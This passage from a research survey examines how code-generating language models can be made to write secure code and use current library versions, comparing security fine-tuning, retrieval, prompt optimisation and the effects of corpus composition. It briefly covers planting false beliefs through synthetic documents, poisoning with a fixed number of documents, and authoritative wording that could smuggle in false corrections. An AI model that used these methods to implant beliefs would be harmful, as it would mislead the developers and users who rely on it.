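To look for an explanation inside the models, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer to tell vulnerable code from secure code. In Seed-Coder-8B, the classifier's confidence peaked at 0.9995 in layer 9 of 32 and fell to 0.857 in the last layer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it fell from 0.89 to 0.33. Four of the five models showed some decline, so part of what a model has computed about a flaw may be hard to use by the time it chooses the next token. This evidence is only suggestive, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

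Their method, DeepGuard, combines the last four layers and feeds the result to a small network that gives a program a security score $\bar{s}$. Training on 803 pairs of flawed and fixed programs minimises

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + w_{\text{sec}}\max\bigl(0,\ \Delta - (\bar{s}_{\text{sec}} - \bar{s}_{\text{vul}})\bigr) + w_{\text{kl}}L_{\text{kl}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on secure code, the second pushes the scores of the two versions at least $\Delta$ apart, and the third keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The weights $w_{\text{sec}}$ and $w_{\text{kl}}$ set the balance between the terms. When the model later writes code, DeepGuard also adjusts the probability of each token according to whether it appeared more often in secure or vulnerable examples.

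That adjustment seems to account for most of the improvement. Seed-Coder-8B wrote correct and secure programs 61.8% of the time before training and 80.7% with the full method, but only 61.5% with the adjustment switched off. The strongest signal in that model was in layer 9, far below the four layers that DeepGuard uses. These results are better evidence for steering a model's output than for the idea that the model learned to program securely from signals in several layers.

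*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one example, a web page greets a user by name. The model QwQ 32B inserted the name directly into the page, which lets an attacker submit a script instead of a name. When told to write secure code, it removed spaces from the name, which doesn't help.

The researchers selected 1,327 ordinary Python tasks in which a security flaw was possible. They told a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, to list the CWEs that might apply, consider each one and then write the code. They then fine-tuned QwQ on the tasks and R1's reasoning, leaving out the instructions to consider CWEs. QwQ's reasoning then covered possible weaknesses without those instructions. It identified the risk in the greeting and made the name harmless before displaying it. The share of its CWEval programs that were correct and secure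 rose from 48.2% to 62.2%, and the process cost less than $100.

Much of this improvement probably came from knowledge QwQ already had. Training it on reasoning it had written itself still raised the share by 8.6 points. Even tasks chosen for their lack of security relevance gave a gain of 7.6 points, as long as the reasoning followed the same routine. Training worked much worse when the instructions for writing the reasoning had named the right CWE, apparently because the examples then skipped the search for possible weaknesses. QwQ benefited from learning to look for flaws before writing code, which is also why so few examples could make a difference against a pretraining corpus full of unsafe code.

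### Weaknesses absent from training

The case for general training depends on whether it carries over to kinds of weakness the examples didn't cover. Wang, Mündler and colleagues tested this most carefully. They trained QwQ only on injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as a command, and tested it on memory errors, then did the reverse. They removed from each training set any task that also involved the other kind of flaw.

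Security improved in both directions, but the size of the gain is uncertain. For memory errors, the paper's table lists 73.3% of all programs as correct and secure, but only 51.3% of correct programs as secure. The first figure can't be larger than the second, so the two rows may have been swapped. As printed, the share of correct and secure programs rose by 8.9 percentage points for memory errors and 24.8 for injection. If the rows were swapped, the gains are 26.0 and 39.3.

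Training also carried over between programming languages. After training on Python alone, the four models in the study wrote correct and secure programs in C, C++, JavaScript and Go 4.5 to 14 percentage points more often. Chen and colleagues also report that vulnerabilities fell for unseen CWEs, by 24.5% according to their abstract and 32% according to their introduction. With DeepGuard, most correct programs were also secure on four CWEs left out of its training, while SVEN did noticeably worse with some models.

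Known fixes for one type of weakness can help a model with related types, even without training. *SEEK* (2026) gives a model fixes from related categories and reports that 85.2% of its answers were correct and secure on 23 tasks from 13 CWEs for which it had no stored fix.

These results make it fairly likely that a model can learn more than the specific repairs in its security training. But the "unseen" weaknesses were absent only from that training. Injection and memory errors are decades old, and the pretraining data almost certainly included both. None of these experiments tests a kind of weakness that was unknown when the model was made.

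### The cost in working code

Security training can make a model worse at programming, sometimes badly. The table shows scores before and after training. Each research group used its own tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful:

| Method | Model | Correct and secure | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder, rerun by Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5%, 20.2% | 79.9%, 62.1% |
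| Learned judge (Wu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5%, 35.8% | 79.9%, 82.7% |
| Token rewards (Quan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.9%, 38.5% | 65.9%, 69.5% |
| Security reasoning (*SecPI*) | QwQ 32B | 48.2%, 62.2% | 59.4%, 52.6% |
| Security reasoning (*SecPI*) | Qwen 32B-D | 46.9%, 54.1% | 53.2%, 55.3% |
| DeepGuard | Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8%, 80.7% | 77.4%, 72.1% |

Security training doesn't always weaken general programming. Both reinforcement learning methods improved it slightly, and security reasoning helped one 32-billion-parameter model while hurting the other. Reasoning that QwQ wrote itself lowered its general programming score by only 3.6 points, about half as much as R1's reasoning did, but also improved security less. With DeepGuard, the damage came from adjusting token probabilities. Without that adjustment, Seed-Coder scored 79.6% on general programming but lost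 most of the security benefit.

Wu and colleagues advertise a relative improvement of about 10% in safe, working code, which amounts to 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points on their three models. Even the better methods leave many unsafe or broken programs, at least in models of this size. Nobody seems to have published comparable before-and-after results for the leading models of late 2026, whose developers may already use similar training.

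### What general skill leaves out

No amount of general skill at writing secure code lets a model infer that someone found a particular release unsafe last week. Better security training might have helped a programmer's assistant avoid the flaw in `requests` while writing the library, but it doesn't help a developer who installs the flawed release. Deprecated functions pose a similar problem, because the name `torch.svd` doesn't show that its maintainers now recommend a different function.

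Some general rules also have details that go out of date. A program should store passwords with a hash that is slow to compute, so that an attacker can't try billions of guesses. The hash needs more rounds as computers get faster, so a model trained on old fixes could use the right kind of hash with too few rounds.

A habit of looking for weaknesses could still help with such facts if it included checking a library's current status before choosing a version. The training examples in these studies were about the code itself, and none tested whether a model would learn to make that check.

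## The case for looking up current facts instead of retraining

An assistant that checks a vulnerability database before choosing a release can use an advisory within minutes of publication. Nobody has to find the outdated copies, decide how much weight the correction deserves or change the model. One new database entry also serves every model that consults the database, including closed models that only their owners can edit.

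The million outdated copies matter much less when the model looks up the answer. They still shape what it would write from memory, but the corrected answer is in its input. But the best argument for looking things up is speed, and PHP's emergency fixes of October 2026 show how little time there can be.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, security researchers at Calif used AI to help build working attacks that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it published them on 21 October.

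InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) lists 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12 as the fixed releases. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records that the public CVE entries for the two flaws appeared at 13:48 and 13:54 UTC on 21 October, a few hours into that day's response.

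By 26 October, attacks had succeeded 35 times against decoy servers running PHP 8.4.26, one release before the fix. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* adds that the researcher running these decoys had deliberately made them easy targets, and that nobody had yet reported widespread exploitation. On the same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. GreyNoise, which also runs decoys, saw its first successful attack on 28 October. Corvin (2026) reported that day in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls.

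From the afternoon of 21 October, a coding assistant with access to the CVE catalogue could have found the correction. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 could not have given it from memory, because their cutoff was June 2026. But a lookup would not have helped on 17 October, because no correction had been published yet. A better answer from an assistant also doesn't repair a server that is already running, and Whittaker wrote on 30 October that much of the internet was still vulnerable.

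The PHP case also shows why a precise query can be safer than a remembered rule. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the flaws affect every release from 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 except the fixed ones. A model that had learned "use 8.4.27 or later" might accept 8.5.11, which has a higher number but is still vulnerable. A program that compares a release with the fixed release in its own series avoids this mistake.

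### How long a correction waits for a new model

Wang and colleagues list cutoffs and release dates for the ten models they tested with PinTrace. The four models whose developers publish a cutoff came out about 7 to 13 months after it. The other six cutoffs are less reliable because they come from asking the models, and they give gaps of 1 to 21 months. Claude Fable 5.1 came out only two to three months after its cutoff, so the gap can be much shorter than it was for most of these models.

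A correction published just after a cutoff also has to wait for the next one. If a developer sets a new cutoff every $T$ months and releases each model $g$ months after its cutoff, a correction published at a random time waits on average

$$g + \frac{T}{2}$$

months before any released model could have trained on it, and at most $g + T$. Alibaba released the tested versions of Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B about seven months apart. With seven months for both $g$ and $T$, the average wait is ten and a half months and the longest is 14. With two months for both, the average is still three months.

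More frequent releases don't necessarily shorten the wait, because a new model can keep the old cutoff, as Claude Fable 5.2 did. Even after a model trains on a correction, the effect may be too small to change its answers. Future training data will contain many reports of the PHP flaws because they were international news, but an ordinary advisory for a small library gets no such coverage.

Model editing is also fast, but everyone who runs a copy of the model has to repeat the edit.

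### Before, during and after writing

A lookup can happen before the model writes anything, while it is writing, or once the code is finished.

Retrieval usually happens first, with a search program ranking documents by how well they match the user's question. BM25, a standard search method that Wang and colleagues used, scores a document $d$ against a question $q$ by

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d) + k\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{d}\right)}.$$

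Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document, $\text{idf}(t)$ is larger for rare words, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar{d}$ is the average document length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. Words that don't occur in the document add nothing to the score. The method is good at finding an advisory from a library's name, because the name is rare and exact, but it can miss a relevant page that uses different words from the question.

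To check version numbers, a program can skip the search and query a vulnerability database directly. A record in OSV, the database that describes the `requests` flaw, may list the affected releases individually or give the release that introduced a flaw and the one that fixed it. Wang and colleagues expanded these ranges using each library's full release history, so they could look up the known CVEs for any version of a library.

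Such a query can return only releases that exist. In PinTrace, about 11% of the versions that models wrote beside imports matched no published release. Wang and colleagues cite a higher figure, 27.76%, from Sonatype's analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations. Sonatype sells tools for managing dependencies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and recommending an upgrade is a different task from writing a program. Its figure therefore doesn't show that PinTrace's is too low. Sonatype also reports that one in five releases published on PyPI in 2025 was associated with a flaw rated high or critical. If that is roughly right, always installing the newest release doesn't remove the need to check it for flaws.

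REPLACEAPI replaces deprecated functions while the model is writing code, using a table of old functions and their replacements. Liu and colleagues explain that when the model writes an old function from the table, the program discards everything after that point, inserts the new name and asks the model to continue. This is better than swapping names in finished code because the model can choose arguments that suit the new function.

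However, replacing the function leaves the text before it unchanged. If the model has written `U, S, V = torch.svd(X)`, the line will now begin `U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd`. The new function returns the third result in a different form, but the model may still use `V` as if nothing had changed. Liu and colleagues also object that the extra calls to the model use time and tokens, which matters when a programmer is waiting for a line of code.

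Scanners read a finished project's list of dependencies and flag every release with a known flaw. A team can run a scanner on every change and reject the ones it flags, so Wang and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that scanning comes too late because the version is already in the project. The better argument for checking earlier is that late repairs can take a lot of work. So few safe releases are in the same major series that the repair might require rewriting code for a different one.

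Substituting a nearby release of a library fixes many installation failures. Wang and colleagues took programs whose libraries would not install even though none of the chosen releases had a known CVE. Without changing the code, they tried up to three earlier and three later releases of each failing library. This solved 17% to 55% of the failures, depending on the model, and only five of the 746 successful substitutions introduced a CVE. Running an automatic repair program on the model's output could therefore help, mainly with code that breaks rather than code that is unsafe.

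### Giving models the safe version

PinTrace includes the most direct test of these remedies for version numbers. Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary prompt with three alternatives. One added an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs. Another listed a specific version for each library, chosen from the database: the newest release without a CVE or, if there was none, the release with the fewest. The last alternative gave these versions together with documentation for the libraries. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version:

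| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction | Safe versions | Safe versions and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% | 16.4% |
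| Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 50.8% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.1% | 50.2% | 19.1% | 17.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 26.6% |

The instruction hardly reduced exposure, but it changed what some models wrote. On BigCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.3% of tasks with the ordinary prompt and 23.6% with the instruction. The model may have picked newer releases, which install more easily, without being able to tell which were safe.

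Listing safe versions reduced the share of tasks with a vulnerable version from 36.7–55.7% across models to 10.9–27.6%. These figures include releases that the researchers filled in when a model gave no version, so part of the drop could come from models giving versions more often. That can explain only some of GPT-5.4's improvement. The share of its tasks containing a vulnerable version it had written itself fell from at least 34.7% to at most 10.9%, a drop of at least 23.8 percentage points.

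The researchers used the same database, at the same date, both to choose the safe versions and to score the answers. The experiment therefore shows that models mostly use a safe version when they are given one. A working system would also depend on the database being correct and up to date.

The safe versions also made programs more likely to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on BigCodeBench rose to 45.9%, and nine of the ten models improved by at least 23 percentage points. GPT-5.4, which already did well, fell from 48.6% to 46.7%. The other models could write working code for the versions they were given, even though those versions were often from a different major series than the ones they would have chosen.

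### Why some exposure remained

For 8.67% of the libraries, every release had at least one CVE, so the prompt listed the one with the fewest. But every model used vulnerable versions more often than that, in 10% to 22% of all library uses.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to libraries that the models added themselves. The prompt listed safe versions only for the libraries the researchers expected, so a model that added another had to choose its version from memory. This probably explains part of the difference. However, a popular library with no safe release counts once among the libraries but many times among the uses, so the 8.67% is not a true minimum. Some models may also have ignored the versions in the prompt, but we can't tell from the published totals.

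A second lookup could cover the added libraries. After the model writes its imports, a program can check each imported library and send back the safe versions. PinTrace supplied versions only once, before the model started.

The documentation made little difference. It consisted of function signatures, which give a function's name and arguments, and the search program picked the 20 most relevant for each library version. Exposure fell for five models and rose for five. Pass rates on BigCodeBench rose for four models and fell for six, with changes ranging from a gain of 1.9 percentage points to a loss of 4.0.

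There was little reason to expect better security, because a function's signature doesn't show which releases are vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the pass rates. First, the search used the words of the question, which describe the user's goal rather than the functions the program will need. Someone who asks how to fit a line to noisy measurements may need `numpy.linalg.lstsq`, whose signature shares no words with the request. Second, the signatures could conflict with what a model had learned about another version of the library.

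Documentation can help when it covers the decisions a program requires. In the study of Java security functions mentioned earlier, relevant documentation prevented many mistakes. A list of loosely related signatures helps much less, so the PinTrace result is stronger evidence about this search method than about documentation in general.

### Better instructions for secure code

The input can also contain general advice. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automatically improved the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. Like retrieval, this works on closed models and needs no change to the weights.

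They began with ordinary programming requests that led models to write insecure code, as judged by the scanner Semgrep. They then had a language model reword each request repeatedly to produce a large, varied set. If $p(x)$ is the chance that request $x$ results in vulnerable code, a new wording $x'$ replaces it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right).$$

The search always accepts a wording that causes more failures and sometimes accepts one that causes fewer, which stops it from getting stuck on a single phrasing. The researchers estimated $p(x)$ by running each request until the estimate was stable enough. By their threshold, a request that fails half the time needs 16 runs. The process produced 80,000 requests. A language model then read the problems the scanner found in the resulting code and revised the system prompt over several rounds.

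Without the improved prompts, models wrote vulnerable code 23% of the time on 250 requests, even when told to write secure code and given the CWEs to avoid. In 12.7% of cases, the code was vulnerable but passed its functional tests. The researchers chose types of request that tend to cause trouble, so these rates don't describe everyday programming. The improved prompts reduced vulnerabilities by up to 48% on leading models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On real requests to coding agents, the share of programs that were secure and passed their tests rose by up to 13.5%.

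Semgrep guided the revisions and also evaluated the results, so some of the gain may be specific to its rules. Like security training, such advice can help a model use what it has already learned, but it can't supply the version number of a new release.

### When looking things up fails

People who favour training can reply that a lookup is only useful if several things go right. Let $\ell$ be the chance that the system looks something up, $r$ the chance that it then finds the right document, and $a$ the chance that the model follows it. When no document arrives, the model gives the corrected answer from memory with probability $s$. If a model that ignores the document always gives the old answer, the overall chance of a corrected answer is

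$$P = \ell r a + (1-\ell r)\,s.$$

In tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 queried the package index for Java 80% of the time, so suppose $\ell$ is 0.8. With made-up values of 0.95 for $r$, 0.9 for $a$ and 0.05 for $s$, the corrected answer appears about 70% of the time. Without tools, $\ell$ is zero and the chance drops to 5%.

**Knowing when to look.** In those tests, agents avoided outdated versions mainly when the installation command selected the version. A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by having a program check every dependency. In the example, raising $\ell$ to 1 increases the chance of a corrected answer to about 86%.

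Looking up current facts is harder when a correction has no obvious trigger. Nothing in a request to store passwords indicates that the recommended number of hashing rounds has gone up, and the code contains no outdated name that a program could match against a table. To look up the current number, the model has to treat the one it learned as possibly outdated.

Models can't always look up current facts. Some organisations run them on networks without internet access, and editors that complete code as someone types may not have time for a search. A local copy of a vulnerability database can help in both cases, but someone has to keep it current. Without a copy, the model can only rely on its training.

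### Whether the model follows what it reads

A model can find the right page and still answer from memory. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, using 3,462 facts and 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They contradicted each fact in 19 ways, such as a plain statement, a rumour, an order or an appeal to an authority. For example, after reading that the capital of France is London, a model had to say whether it was Paris and, separately, whether it was London. The model counted as following the text only if it answered no to Paris and yes to London.

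Larger models followed the text less than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models followed it less than the versions without that tuning. Orders ("Remember that..."), formal language and appeals to authority were especially persuasive. Tentative statements and reports of what somebody believes were among the least persuasive.

This suggests presenting a correction as a direct instruction that names its source, for example "According to the maintainers' advisory, use release 2.32.4 or later." However, anyone who wants to plant a false correction can use the same wording.

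The trend with size may be less of a problem for the largest models when the fact is a new release number, because every statement in the test was false. Most people would want a model to reject the claim that London is the capital of France, and a new release number is far more believable. With code, a model's memory sometimes overrides the text it is given, but usually doesn't. In PinTrace, GPT-5.4 ended with the lowest exposure of any model after receiving safe versions, while the small Qwen3-30B kept more exposure than most. In the tests by Ashik and colleagues, models still used the old function in perhaps one answer in 25 after reading about the change.

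The amount of detail in the text also matters. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared a single false sentence with a paragraph of consistent, persuasive evidence for the same claim. With the paragraph, models almost always gave the answer in the text. In a test of world capitals, the small model Gemma-2b gave the remembered answer a probability of only 0.03. An advisory that explains the flaw and the fix may therefore work better than a bare version number, although PinTrace's bare numbers worked fairly well.

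In the same study, Li and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. Earlier work had proposed that some attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text, promote remembered answers and others promote answers from the input. Li and colleagues found that the same head could do either. Switching off one head in Gemma-2b made the answer from the input 13 percentage points more likely when the conflicting input was a single sentence, but 17 points less likely when it was a paragraph.

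Combining changes could also weaken their effect. Switching off the three most helpful heads raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14. The researchers' method, JuICE, avoids some of this interference by running the model twice. It records the output of selected heads in the first run and adds a scaled copy in the second, which can push the model towards either its memory or the text. A developer could use JuICE to make a model rely more on retrieved advisories. The method requires access to the model's internal activity and roughly doubles the computation, and the researchers tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

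Old knowledge may interfere even when the prompt contains the new information. In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a paper for a February 2026 security workshop, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues gave three models descriptions of 384 vulnerabilities, half from before the models' training cutoffs and half from after. The models had to judge, for instance, whether attackers were already exploiting each flaw and could automate the attack. The models tended to do better on the newer flaws, which they could not have seen in training.

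Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the training data contained early reports whose assessments later changed. A flaw that nobody had exploited when it was announced may be under attack a month later, but the model may have learned the first report. However, they didn't inspect the training data, and the newer flaws may have been easier to judge. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also from 2024. If their explanation is right, lookup works best for corrections that came after the training cutoff and less well for those that contradict years of training data.

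### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

The two approaches are difficult to rank on safety corrections because PinTrace compares prompts with each other, and the studies of editing and unlearning compare training methods with each other. The closest results concern library functions. Ashik and colleagues' models adopted a change in about 75% of answers after reading a description of it. Lin and colleagues' edited models used the new function in 74% to 84% of programs that differed from the one used for the edit. These figures don't clearly show which approach works better, because the models, functions and definitions of success all differed.

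Lookup has a clearer advantage when there are many corrections. Adding an entry to a database doesn't damage the entries already there, whereas editing small code models to update dozens of functions badly damaged the models. Newer editing methods narrow this gap, at least for simple facts.

Training has the advantage when a correction should affect code that never mentions it. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false baking temperature, and the model used that temperature in a program for a smart oven, without any document in the prompt. A retrieval system would have had to match a request about an oven controller to a page about cakes.

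### Finding out which corrections need training

A fair comparison would test four versions of the same model on the same corrections: one unchanged, one with retrieval, one trained further on the corrections, and one with both. The corrections should include version numbers, function names and rules such as the number of hashing rounds, with some of each from before and after the model's training cutoff. Researchers would also need to record whether the system looked for the correction, whether it found the right page and whether the finished code followed it, because a single success rate wouldn't show which step had failed.

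The most informative comparison would be how often models follow old and new corrections when the right page is already in the prompt. If they follow both equally often, outdated training data is not a major obstacle, and training is needed mainly where lookups are unlikely or impossible. If they follow older corrections less often, some widespread habits will need retraining even in systems with good search.

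The formula also lets a developer compare two uses of training. Improving the model's memory by one percentage point raises the chance of a corrected answer by $1-\ell r$ points, which is 0.24 in the example. Making the model one point more likely to look things up raises it by $r(a-s)$ points, or 0.81. With those numbers, each point gained by teaching the model to check would help more than three times as much as a point gained by teaching it the corrections, and checking would still help after the next advisory.

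## What decides which of two conflicting statements a model adopts

Any plan to train on corrections depends on which of two conflicting statements a model adopts. If the model adopts the more common one, it makes sense to give corrections more weight and clean the corpus. If it adopts the better-presented one, polished rewrites make sense. If training favoured true statements by itself, a developer could leave most of the old files alone.

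### Correct answers against wrong ones

*Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) argues that training favours consistent answers, whether or not they are true. A model that predicts text well has in effect found a short description of it. One rule for expanding brackets accounts for every correct solution in a corpus, but random mistakes follow no rule, so a model has to memorise each one separately. The correct rule should therefore win even when random mistakes are just as common. It loses this advantage if the mistakes follow a rule of their own.

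That March 2026 paper was the first version of the study of right and wrong solutions described earlier. In the revised version, Krestnikov tested the argument more strictly and withdrew part of it.

The main test used 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A random mistake might turn $6x + 15 - 4x$ into $2x + 11$, while a consistent false rule would always expand $a(b+c)$ as $ab + c$. For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong answer the error-generating program could have produced, then measured how the model divided its probability between the correct answer and all the wrong ones. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct answer a probability of 50%.

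Against random errors, the results depended heavily on the measure:

| Parameters | Correct answer's share of the probability | Head-to-head comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 72% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87% |

Only the largest model assigned more than half of its probability to the correct answer. The smaller models assigned less because they were bad at the arithmetic and spread their probability over many wrong answers, not because they preferred mistakes. Even after training on text without any errors, a model of the smallest size assigned only 64.1% to the correct answer in a related test, compared with 99.7% for one of the largest size.

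When the false answers followed one consistent rule, no model favoured the correct answer. The correct answer's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, probably falling below 50% because the false answers were slightly shorter. On problems where both answers had the same length, it ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

The head-to-head score exaggerates a model's preference for correct answers because it compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the rest equally among ten wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets 5%, so the correct one wins every comparison, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. A consistent false rule gives only one wrong answer, so this problem doesn't affect the earlier results for consistent errors that outnumbered correct solutions.

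The claim that the preference for correct answers grows as the false system gets more complicated did not hold under the stricter measure. In the smallest model, the correct answer won 46.6% of comparisons against one false rule and 88.3% when the corpus mixed ten false rules. But its share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%, so its win rate rose only because the wrong answers were split among more rules. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that correct answers do worse than chance against a consistent rule and that models of every size favour correct answers over random errors.

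A modest preference remains, and it also appears in somewhat larger models. In models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were random and 49.3% to 50.7% when they followed a consistent rule.

### Why outdated code may escape this preference

Outdated code resembles the consistent rule, and version pins illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a million outdated pins were spread evenly over 50 old releases, with 20,000 pins each. Giving each of the 50 corrections a weight of 400 would make the corrected release as common as any one old release. With any more weight, a model that always gives its most probable answer would switch to the corrected release, despite giving it only about 2% of the probability. If all the outdated pins were for the same release, the switch would require a weight above 20,000.

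Krestnikov found a similar difference in what models wrote. When they chose the most probable character at each step, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule. Real version numbers seem closer to the consistent false rule, since 75% of the numbers that models wrote for `requests` were 2.31.0.

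Variety among the wrong answers also helps the correct answer less if a model can predict which wrong answer comes next. In another experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem decided which of ten errors appeared. In the models with 418 million parameters or more, the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. When the error depended on two or three digits, which was harder to learn, the share was between 47% and 50%. The experiment couldn't show whether the models had moved towards the false answers or had only become less sure of the correct one. Between the correct answer and the error that the digit selected, the correct answer still had about two thirds of the probability.

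Outdated code often varies in this predictable way. A project whose other libraries date from 2019 probably also pins a release of `requests` from around that time, so a model can infer from the surrounding lines which old version number to write.

It therefore seems unwise to rely on training alone to filter out an outdated practice. The earlier caveats about small models and artificial mathematics still apply, but a test on Wikipedia text also supports this conclusion. When Krestnikov consistently replaced names in half of the paragraphs, models preferred the original version in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons.

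Text that shows an answer failing might change this. When problems with a consistent false rule also included steps that checked the result, the smallest model preferred the correct answer in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2%. This is the head-to-head score, so the true effect may be smaller. If the effect carries over to code, outdated examples that call removed functions should be easier to correct than those that use vulnerable releases. Calling a removed function produces an error, and people often ask about these errors on forums, but a vulnerable release usually runs normally.

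### Why models favour formal text

Li and colleagues tested presentation in *Formality is Favored*, using biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two sets of facts that disagreed about their birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five texts in one style gave the first set and five in another style gave the second. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all of them, the researchers checked which version of each fact the model considered more probable:

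| Styles in conflict | Facts on which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Each fact had only one conflicting version, so splitting can't have inflated these scores. The model preferred newspapers to novels 64.8% of the time even when the test sentences read like a novel, so it wasn't merely matching their style. Larger models also had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

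To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers invented newspapers that the model couldn't have seen before. For some people, extra biographies in a neutral style matched one group of newspapers' claims more often than the other's. The model then tended to adopt that group's claims about other people, for whom there were no extra biographies. When the biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference.

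The model could also learn this from a number. In one experiment, all the texts cited the same invented publication, but those with volume numbers below 1,000 agreed with the neutral biographies more often than those above, or the reverse. The model learned to favour whichever range agreed more often, whether its numbers were high or low. Because a volume number works much like a date, this gives some hope that models will learn to prefer recent documents.

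Li and colleagues then changed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when neutral texts supported both equally, and reversed when they supported novels nine times as often as newspapers. Formal style thus seems to help because formal text usually agrees with other text, although the researchers tested this only by fine-tuning on invented biographies, not in pretraining.

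### What this means for terse advisories

If we generously treat the table's highest score, 63.9%, as a probability, the odds are about 1.8 to 1, so an advisory's formal style helps less than doubling the number of corrections. The example with a million outdated copies required a factor of 20,000.

The advantage could even become a disadvantage because, as with source labels, a model that trains on many advisories and much more old code might learn that advisory-style text is a poor guide to what programs contain. Nobody seems to have tested this.

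Even a two-line notice that names the library and the safe release could be good training text, provided that enough varied documents agree with it. When Slocum and colleagues revised the synthetic documents they used to teach false claims, stating the claim more directly and removing contradictions helped substantially, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Crediting the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, perhaps because it made the documents more generic.

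The claims an advisory quotes may influence a model more than the advisory's tone. In another test, the researchers began each synthetic document with a warning that it was false, and in one version they also listed the false parts. The warnings did little or nothing to stop the model from adopting plausible claims, even though it could easily tell, when asked directly, that the documents were unreliable.

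This is a concern for tutorials that show ten lines of vulnerable code under the heading "do not do this", because the model may learn to write the code despite the heading. The comparison isn't exact, since the synthetic documents argued for the false claim at length, while an advisory argues against the old practice. Still, a cautious developer could keep the quoted code but exclude it from the training loss, so that it provides context for the fix without the model being trained to produce it.

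Models do respond to named sources when both statements are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or product. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference. A simpler precaution for a coding assistant that searches the web is to remove duplicate claims from the results, so that five copies of an old tutorial don't outweigh one advisory.

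### Whether number or share matters

A developer also needs to know whether a correction requires a certain number of copies or a certain share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that nearly the same number of documents can instil a behaviour in a large corpus as in a small one, when nothing else in the training data contradicts that behaviour. If corrections worked the same way, 50 documents would be about as effective in either corpus.

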